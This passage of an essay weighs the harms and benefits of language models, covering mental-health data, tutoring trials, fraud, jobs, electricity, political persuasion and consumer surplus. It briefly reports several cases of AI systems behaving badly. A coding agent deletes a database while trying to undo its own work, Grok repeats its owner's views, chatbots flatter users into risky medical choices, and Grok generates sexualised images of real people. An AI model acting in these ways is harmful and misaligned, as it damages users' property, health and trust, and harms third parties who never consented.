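We cannot add the two numbers together, because some people show both kinds of sign. Each number may also be far from the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system produces false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when those are rare. For example, if 400,000 of the 800 million users were really planning suicide in a given week, and the system caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, it would flag 360,000 people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly. The total would be close to OpenAI's 1.2 million, but more than two thirds of it would be false alarms. A system that missed many real cases would instead undercount them.

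Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how many suicides or psychotic episodes ChatGPT had caused. Many of these people would have been in distress without it, and some turn to it because they are in distress. Suppose that in one week conversations with ChatGPT led ten people to suicide who would otherwise have lived, and stopped twenty who would otherwise have died. If those numbers were swapped, the count of users in distress would be the same. What would have happened without ChatGPT also differs from person to person. One user might have talked to a worried parent instead, while another would have had nobody to talk to at three in the morning.

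There is some evidence that chatbots help people in distress. Fang et al. and Kirk et al. both cite earlier studies linking chatbot use to less loneliness and to the relief or prevention of suicidal thoughts. Kirk et al.'s own trial found no such general benefit, but it recruited a cross-section of British adults, most of whom would not have been in crisis. The average result could easily hide a large benefit or a large harm to a few people. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

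The evidence is clearer that developers could have prevented some of the dangerous replies. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. In automated grading, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version, from August. On suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, and the company was grading its own product against its own standard. Even clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Still, an improvement this large within about two months suggests that many of the earlier failures came from how OpenAI had trained the model and were avoidable.

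### Learning less

A chatbot can also harm its users by doing work they need to do themselves. Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had safeguards and was meant to give hints instead of answers.

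Bastani and colleagues report that two chatbots, GPT Base and GPT Tutor, improved students' practice scores by 48% and 127% respectively. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. This loss was largely absent among students who had used GPT Tutor. The researchers think students had relied on GPT Base to get through the exercises without learning how to do them.

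GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented harm, but students who scored much higher while practicing with it did no better on the exam than students who had used a textbook. Teachers who judge a chatbot by how well students do while using it could therefore badly overestimate how much the students learn.

Later studies suggest the result depends on how people use the chatbot. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, an April 2026 paper, reports a finding similar to the Turkish one. But the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's trial learned more with a chatbot, at least when they used it for explanations. The Turkish trial covered only a few lessons and used a 2023 model, so it cannot show whether years of such practice would leave students permanently less able.

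Some of this loss may not matter. Few adults regret being slow at long division, and a student who will always have a chatbot may never need to solve certain equations alone. But a student who cannot solve an equation is less likely to notice when the chatbot gets it wrong.

### Wrong answers and agents' mistakes

Wrong answers are most dangerous when users act on them without asking anyone else. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI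 Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The state attorneys general also complain of bad tax advice, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often this happens, because someone whom ChatGPT correctly sends to hospital has no reason to sue. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is a more useful comparison. Experts found fault with only a small share of the outputs they reviewed, and a clinician could overrule those, whereas a person asking ChatGPT at home has no such check. Sycophancy probably adds to the danger, since people who would rather not see a doctor may phrase their question in a way that invites the chatbot to agree.

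An AI agent can do damage before its user has read anything. In Carlini's example of the deleted database, the programmer does not check the coding model's work, and the model gets stuck and tries to undo its changes by deleting things. In 2025, Carlini thought such accidents were still fairly rare because few parts of the economy used the models. Use of the models has since spread, and OpenAI began adding a system of autonomous agents to ChatGPT in October 2026.

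Small error rates add up when an agent works through a long task. If each step has a probability p of destroying something important, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such accident in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident at each step, a task of 1,000 steps has nearly a 10% chance of ending in one. Better models lower the risk per step, but users also give them tasks with more steps. Users can limit the damage by keeping backups and by not letting an agent delete anything without permission. But each request for permission takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so users will be tempted to stop checking once the agent has worked well for a while.

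## How language models harm people other than the user

People can stop using a chatbot they find flattering or unreliable, but those harmed by someone else's use of one can't protect themselves that way. A stranger may use a chatbot to alter a woman's photograph, or a household's electricity bill may rise because a data centre has opened nearby. These harms are externalities, and the people who decide how a model is used have little reason to limit them.

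Suppose a man would pay 50 cents for a fake nude picture of a colleague, and the picture costs the seller two cents to make. Both gain from the sale, so it goes ahead, even if the colleague would have paid $5,000 to prevent it. More generally, let v be what a use is worth to the user, c what it costs to provide, and e the harm to everyone else. The user and seller can both gain whenever v > c, but people as a whole gain only when v > c + e. Competition does not prevent sales that do more harm than good, because a seller who refuses them loses those customers and gains nothing from the victims, who aren't customers.

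For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts over three anonymous rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, in which people take more risk when others bear the consequences, and note that it is common wherever engineers look after public safety. Airline passengers are in the same position, yet flying is safe, partly because a crash costs the airline and the manufacturer so much. How well the public is protected from AI therefore depends a good deal on whether developers also suffer from the harm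 their models do, and how soon.

### Sexual images made without consent

The clearest example so far began on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Users could ask the company's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly from its X account. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted over 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Many users had asked it to take the clothes off women and children.

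Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about three million. Its definition was wider because it included men and anyone in underwear or swimwear. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud found people in minimal attire in 53% of another 20,000 images, mostly from the week before the peak. These percentages do not measure the number of victims, since some users, like Musk, were altering pictures of themselves, and the Center did not say how many of the people pictured had consented, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily.

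The figure for children is based on 101 images in the Center's sample. Scaled up to the whole period, that gives about 23,000 images, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Even the lower end of that range is appalling. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the total as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too strong because the Center was extrapolating and its definition of a sexualised image was broader than the legal one.

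Tools for making fake nudes existed long before Grok, so some of these images would have appeared anyway, but probably not many. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos and still pictures are not directly comparable, but the fourteenfold jump in Grok's output within days suggests that most of its users would not have looked for a specialist site. The role of language models is harder to isolate. Image generators can work without a chatbot, but the chatbot reduced the task to typing a sentence, and X supplied the audience.

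X had reasons to let this continue. On 6 January its head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. His post did not mention the images, so it does not show how much they contributed. Two days later X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said it would stop the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By then several governments had begun investigations. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

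The speed of these changes shows that xAI could have limited the harm earlier. Internal documents indicate that two or three people worked on Grok's safety for most of 2025, according to a report that Vergnolle cites. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and none of its three reports had covered Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

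Regulators have been slow to impose penalties. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It opened a case on 12 January 2026, and by mid-October it had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not made a finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect at the start of December, but 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper means of enforcing it, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still reachable in the EU afterwards, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans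 AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

A private lawsuit might be more effective. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, which had produced sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026). If she wins, people who never used a chatbot may be able to hold its maker to account, and the developer would start to include e in its calculations.

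### Fraud and blackmail

Labour has always limited fraud, because a criminal who writes to a thousand people must either send them all the same message or spend a long time on each. Language models remove much of that constraint. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Carlini points out that criminals who get into a computer could instead have a model read everything on it, find something embarrassing and write a blackmail letter about it. A great many people have something they would pay to keep quiet, even though most have never had an affair or lied on a CV. Carlini wrote in November 2025 that some malware had already begun to do this kind of blackmail.

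The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.877 billion that SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives for all internet crime reported to the bureau. Most of the AI losses, $632 million, came from investment scams. The FBI confirmed the use of AI in only 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to such scams, going by the figures in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

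The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, which is plausible, since victims can seldom tell who or what wrote a well-written message. SecureWorld calls the $893 million total a floor. That may well be true of losses in which criminals used AI, but the losses AI caused could be lower, because some of the same criminals would have robbed some of the same people with older methods. The total also covers other kinds of AI, including cloned voices and faked videos. The extra fraud due to language models in 2025 could therefore have been anywhere from a small fraction of $893 million to several times as much.

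### Software flaws

Until recently, an attacker who wanted a new way into a program could hire an expensive expert, run a simple tool that finds only easy bugs, or reuse a flaw that someone else had found. Language models offer something between the expert and the simple tool. Carlini cites CyberGym, a test from a group at Berkeley in which models try to find known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model found around 13% of the flaws when the group wrote its paper. By November 2025, a newer one found 66% when allowed thirty attempts at each. Allowing thirty attempts is fair because an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

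Defenders can use the same models to find security flaws. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

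The defenders won that race, but it was close. Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was, and they need only one site that has not installed it. Defenders have a long-term advantage because a fixed flaw stays fixed, so models that find flaws faster could eventually leave fewer for attackers to find. Until then, website owners who never chose to use AI have to install updates faster than they used to. PHP is also a well-known project that many people were watching. Nobody audits a small company's neglected software, and a criminal who finds a flaw there will not announce it.

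### Jobs

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ widely. Dario Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, which would leave most jobs as they are.

Losing work to AI is also a different kind of externality from a faked photograph. When an employer buys a chatbot instead of hiring a graduate, part of what the graduate loses goes to others, because the employer saves a salary and may cut its prices. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. It can make society richer overall, but it still harms the graduate, who had no say in the decision.

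The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that ADP served throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have stood at 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89, and

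1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19,

a shortfall of 19%. On the same measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers did this by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rose where people use it to help with tasks they still do themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge gained through years of practice. Across all ages, they found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

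They present this as a description, not as proof that AI is the cause, and their own checks support that caution. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, who may have fared badly in recent years for other reasons. In the main regression, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, with a confidence interval that runs from about 20 points to slightly below zero. Employment in the two groups had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

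However, the adjustment for education may overcorrect. If AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Other explanations fit less well, because the gap remains when technology firms and computing jobs are left out, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support, software development and journalism, and linked the answers to official records of each worker's pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out an average effect of more than 2% on pay or hours up to December 2024. Even people who used chatbots every day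 and reported large productivity gains earned no more and worked no less. Of those who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other work tasks.

Neither study found that chatbots had changed pay, though the American one found that employers had changed how many people they hired. The studies differ on why young people are finding fewer jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If chatbots were replacing new recruits, one would expect a steeper decline at the workplaces that encouraged their use.

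This objection is serious but has two weaknesses. The Danish data stop at the end of 2024, when models could do far less than they can now, and much of the widening in the American data came later. Comparing one firm with another also misses anything that affects both. A company that has not adopted AI may still put off hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, or because its clients now use a chatbot to do the work themselves. It seems more likely than not that AI accounts for some of the American shortfall in 2026, but the 19% figure is closer to an upper limit on its share than to a best guess.

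### Electricity and climate

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is under 2% of the world's total. The agency expects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The growth attributable to AI would therefore be roughly

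0.75 × (1,000 − 485) ≈ 386 terawatt-hours a year.

At 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the present world average, generating this electricity would emit about 170 million tonnes a year, or around half a percent of the world's emissions from energy. Building new gas plants or solar farms for data centres, or keeping old coal plants open for them, would change that figure. AI by itself is a small part of the climate problem, but its fast growth makes other cuts in emissions harder to achieve.

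The local effects are larger. Carlini notes that one gigawatt supplies about a million American homes and that New York City uses around ten, so a ten-gigawatt data centre would add as much demand to the grid as another New York City. He says that some people's bills have more than doubled. We can't infer the usual effect from such extreme cases, and a data centre can either raise or lower bills.

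A simplified electricity price has two parts. If F is the yearly cost of power lines and other equipment, Q is the amount of electricity sold and g is the cost of generating each unit, then

price = F / Q + g.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on equipment and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the equipment costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it requires $100 million a year of new equipment, the equipment charge falls to 9.2 cents, because the data centre helps pay for existing lines. If it requires $400 million, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. The cost of generation, g, also rises when buyers compete for too few power stations.

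Both outcomes have occurred in the United States. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown fastest over the previous five years tended to have smaller price rises. In the region run by PJM, a grid operator that covers all or part of 13 states, the market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of a $14.7 billion bill for reserving power stations in 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. Spare capacity probably explains the difference, because new customers lower prices while there is plenty of it and raise them once it runs out. The International Energy Agency says delays in grid connections and shortages of equipment are now holding back construction, so price increases will probably become more common unless regulators make data centres pay for what they need.

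Computing power used for chatbots is also unavailable for other work. Carlini quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of the Chinese company Baidu, where staff using AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their research and give their chips to the team building a rival to ChatGPT. Patients might have benefited from the suspended research.

### Persuasion and overload

A chatbot that misleads a voter can harm other people, because the voter helps choose their government. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how well models can change political opinions by having nearly 77,000 people each discuss one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and a well-chosen instruction up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly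 by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The same skill can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. So whether AI persuasion does harm depends on who instructs the model. Both experiments paid people to hold a conversation, whereas a campaign cannot make voters talk to its chatbot.

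Campaigns have so far used AI mostly to make advertisements. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, up from about $60,000 in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Some of the ads used AI as a harmless substitute for stock footage, and others were deepfakes, such as an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) that more than 70% of 220 videos researchers had identified by 11 October did not disclose the use of AI. Spending is a poor guide to harm because it does not measure how many people believed the ads or voted differently as a result. Most of the ads also relied more on video generators than on language models.

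Overload is easier to demonstrate than deception. AI has made scientific papers much quicker to write but not much quicker to judge, so each weak paper takes time from moderators and readers. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before formal review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. The site then limited each person to two submissions a month and explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Perhaps few people had been posting more than two a month before the limit.

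Some of the extra papers must be good, given AI's recent contributions to mathematics, and AI has greatly helped researchers who struggle to write in English. The limit applies equally to these researchers and to people who submit thin papers. A scientist with three sound results in a month now has to hold one back because other people use chatbots to produce papers with little in them.

### Control over what models say

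A company that runs a chatbot has a more direct influence over what people read than a social network does, because it decides how the text is written, while a social network chooses which of its users' posts to promote. In 2025, when users asked Grok about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for Musk's opinion and repeated it. Its developers said they had not intended this and later said they had fixed it. Carlini accepts that explanation for the sake of argument and worries more about a widely used chatbot doing the same on purpose. He compares the danger to social media's role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, where a United Nations investigator said social media had a "determining role" in the violence.

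Competition gives some protection. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, people noticed what it was doing, and anyone who disliked it could switch to another chatbot. Competition works less well against a slant that users cannot see. If a model leaves out one side's best argument, or describes one party's policies a little more warmly, the slant might go unnoticed for years, and users who agree with it have no reason to leave. The most popular chatbot has over a billion users, so even a small slant could matter in a close election, though nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

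### Training on unlicensed work

Language models learn from books, articles, pictures and computer code, and developers copied most of this without asking the people who made it. Developers argue that a model learns from a book much as a human writer does and rarely reproduces the text. Authors reply that no human reads millions of books and then produces competing ones for a few cents.

American courts have accepted part of each argument. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books the company had bought was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence that they had lost sales. He added that training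 without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

The settlement compensated authors for piracy but not for competition from language models, which may prove the greater loss and is hard to price. Removing a single novel from the training data would leave a model virtually no worse, so a developer bargaining with one novelist would offer next to nothing. Novelists who negotiate separately will therefore receive far less than their combined work is worth to the developer, whose model would be much worse at writing fiction if it were trained without any novels. They can do better only by bargaining together or by persuading the courts that developers need permission.

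## Adding the benefits and harms together

Anyone who wants a single verdict on language models has to put effects as different as exam marks and faked photographs into a common unit, which for economists is usually money. Reaching a verdict also means choosing a baseline, deciding how much of each change to attribute to the models, and picking a period to cover. A count that stops in 2026 would include the graduates who could not find work but leave out any drug that a model helps to bring to patients in 2035.

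Measuring benefits and harms in money favours richer people. Suppose a chatbot is worth $100 to a lawyer who earns $200,000 and costs $50 to a shop assistant who earns $25,000. Adding up the dollars gives a net gain of $50. If a dollar instead matters in inverse proportion to income, the lawyer's gain counts as 100 / 200,000 = 0.0005 and the assistant's loss as 50 / 25,000 = 0.002, so the loss is four times the gain. Richer Americans are also more likely to expect AI to benefit them. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2025), 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those below $50,000 thought it would do more harm than good. If both groups are right, adding up the dollars makes AI look better than it is.

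### What users would need to be paid

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Sales figures don't include it, which matters for chatbots because most people pay nothing for them. Economists can estimate it by asking users how much money they would want to give the product up. Subscribers would also save the fee, so the amount they ask for is already net of the price.

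The economist Avinash Collis presented an estimate for the United States in 2024:

82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 ≈ $97 billion a year.

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson compare consumers' estimated $97 billion gain from AI tools with the roughly $7 billion in revenue that the main companies earned from them in the United States. Collis concludes that consumers received about 93% of the gains, or 97 / (97 + 7). This calculation counts all revenue as a gain to the companies, although they spent much of it on running the models.

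Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe a newer version in detail. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers. If S(p) is the share of users who would turn down p dollars, the average value per user is the area under that curve:

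average value = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ S(p) dp.

A user who would hold out for $80 turns down every smaller sum, and so adds 80 to the area.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

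The average is about eleven times the median, so a small group accounts for much of the total. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500. The calculation assumes that each of them values the tools at $500, so they contribute about 0.12 × 500 = $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may value the tools at far more than that. Because the offers were hypothetical, others may have refused $500 that they would have accepted in cash.

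People who depend on a chatbot in an unhealthy way would also want a lot of money to give it up, so their dependence raises the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out addiction, companies' profits and effects on other people. They also leave out users over 64 and may miss some of the value of AI built into other products, such as search engines.

### Subtracting the costs to other people

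The figures below illustrate how large the costs to others would have to be to cancel $172 billion. Most of the assumptions are invented, and several are deliberately high.

| Yearly cost in the United States | Assumption | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Five times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 | 4.5 |
| Electricity bills | Twice the $9.3 billion attributed to data centres in the PJM region | 18.6 |
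| Climate | 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at $200 a tonne | 20.0 |
| Lost work | 500,000 young people each lose $20,000 | 10.0 |
| Faked sexual images | One million victims at $5,000 each | 5.0 |
| Deaths | 1,000 deaths at $13 million each | 13.0 |
| Total | | 71.1 |

These costs leave a net benefit of about $101 billion, and doubling them would still leave $30 billion. Deaths alone would cancel the benefit only if there were about 8,800 a year, equal to nearly a fifth of all American suicides, and no evidence suggests a number that high. The table leaves out voters misled by a slanted chatbot, because nobody knows how to put a dollar value on that harm.

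Lowering the benefits as well can reverse the result. If the users who refused $500 would really have accepted $100, the average value falls by 0.12 × 400 = $48, and the yearly surplus drops to about $106 billion. That is more than the costs in the table, but less than double those costs.

The baseline matters more than any of these prices. The survey measures how much one person would want to be paid to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, but society has to choose whether anyone should have it. The two choices can differ because people may use a product every day and still wish that nobody used it.

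### Products that users wish did not exist

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for this by asking more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked what that price would be if the researchers had already offered all the other participants at the student's university money to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all the participants, themselves included, deactivate together. The researchers would later offer some students a random sum and hold them to their answers, which gave students a reason not to exaggerate.

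| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Quitting after the others have been asked to quit | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure TikTok makes its users better off by $55. Compared with a campus without it, it makes them worse off by $24. The difference is the cost of being left out:

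value of having the app while others do = value of the app's existence − value of being without it while others have it,

55 = −24 − (−79).

The average TikTok user therefore expects to lose $79 from being off the app while others are still on it. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. They ran the same experiment on map apps, which people can enjoy even if no one else uses them, and students wanted to keep those.

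Users disagree more than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone quit. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app when asked directly, which fits poorly with the 60%. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen to see the apps go. On the other hand, students thought the mass Instagram deactivation was less likely than not to happen, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence.

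Some uses of chatbots are like map apps, which help a person regardless of who else uses them. Others are like TikTok, which is hard to give up while everyone else keeps using it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the same answer whether or not the neighbours use ChatGPT. But if every job applicant has a chatbot polish their covering letter, nobody stands out, and anyone who stops will look worse than the rest. Students marked against one another and freelancers bidding for the same work face similar pressure. Chatbots can also weaken shared resources. When programmers ask a chatbot instead of posting on a public forum, the forum has fewer new answers for everyone else, which makes the chatbot harder to do without.

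In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83% of users looked for information with the tools and about half used them for work. Most of the value probably does not depend on keeping up with other people, but some of it does. With the costs in the table above, the net benefit disappears if more than

1 − 71.1 / 172.3 ≈ 59%

of the value is of the kind that would vanish if everyone gave up AI together. If users would pay to have everyone give it up, as with TikTok, the balance is negative before anyone subtracts a cost.

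The closest evidence on chatbots is a YouGov poll described in TechRadar's *It's not just you*, in which 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55% would get rid of it and 27% would keep it. Young people are among the heaviest users of these tools, so some of them presumably use what they would abolish. But respondents' answers had no consequences for them, the question also covered image generators, and people might want AI gone because they fear for their jobs rather than because they feel forced to use it. Repeating the campus experiment with ChatGPT would be much more informative, since students would have money at stake.

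### Arguments about the balance

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that companies exaggerate what AI can do, while it harms workers, artists and people subject to automated decisions. They are right that much of the harm falls on people who gain little. But AI can bring large benefits even if companies oversell it. Bender and Hanna's doubts about those benefits were easier to defend in 2023. Since then, randomised trials have found that carefully designed AI tools improve exam scores, and models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

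Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is a more precise reason to expect little benefit. He also argues that some of the new work AI makes possible, such as designing ways to manipulate people online, adds to measured output while making people worse off. This second point matters more for the balance, because even a 0.07-point increase would be a gain unless the harms outweighed it. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, it would be worth about $21 billion in the first year and more in each later year. His forecast may also miss some benefits. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, cited in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it saves time or improves quality.

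Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising language models, was more cautious. In early 2023 he wrote in *The long shadow of GPT* that "the only intellectually honest answer is to say we don't yet know" whether they would be net positive. He expected them to cause harm and worried most about kinds that nobody had thought of. Some of his specific fears have come true, including a flood of machine-written submissions and scams, but others, such as mass-produced falsehoods deciding an election, remain unproven. There is far more evidence now than when he wrote, but much of it covers average effects over a few weeks, and the largest harms and benefits may take years to appear.

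Supporters can cite *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses internet browsing records and concludes that ChatGPT makes households more productive at unpaid tasks and leaves them more time for leisure online. That is a gain if they enjoy it, though they may spend some of that time on the apps that the students in Bursztyn's study would pay to shut down.

Others argue from history. Carlini quotes an 1863 letter to a newspaper that called for "war to the death" against machines, and notes that machines have since made life much better. He left the comparison out of his talk because he did not want to imply that language models would turn out the same way. Benefits that build up over 150 years also do little for someone who loses a job in the first ten.

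For Americans in 2026, existing AI models seem more likely to be a net benefit than a net harm. For the harm to outweigh the benefit, harm to others would have to be much larger than anyone has shown, or most users would have to be caught in a trap like TikTok's. There is too little evidence to rule out the second possibility. We can also infer little from this estimate about countries where people have fewer doctors and teachers and less protection against fraud.

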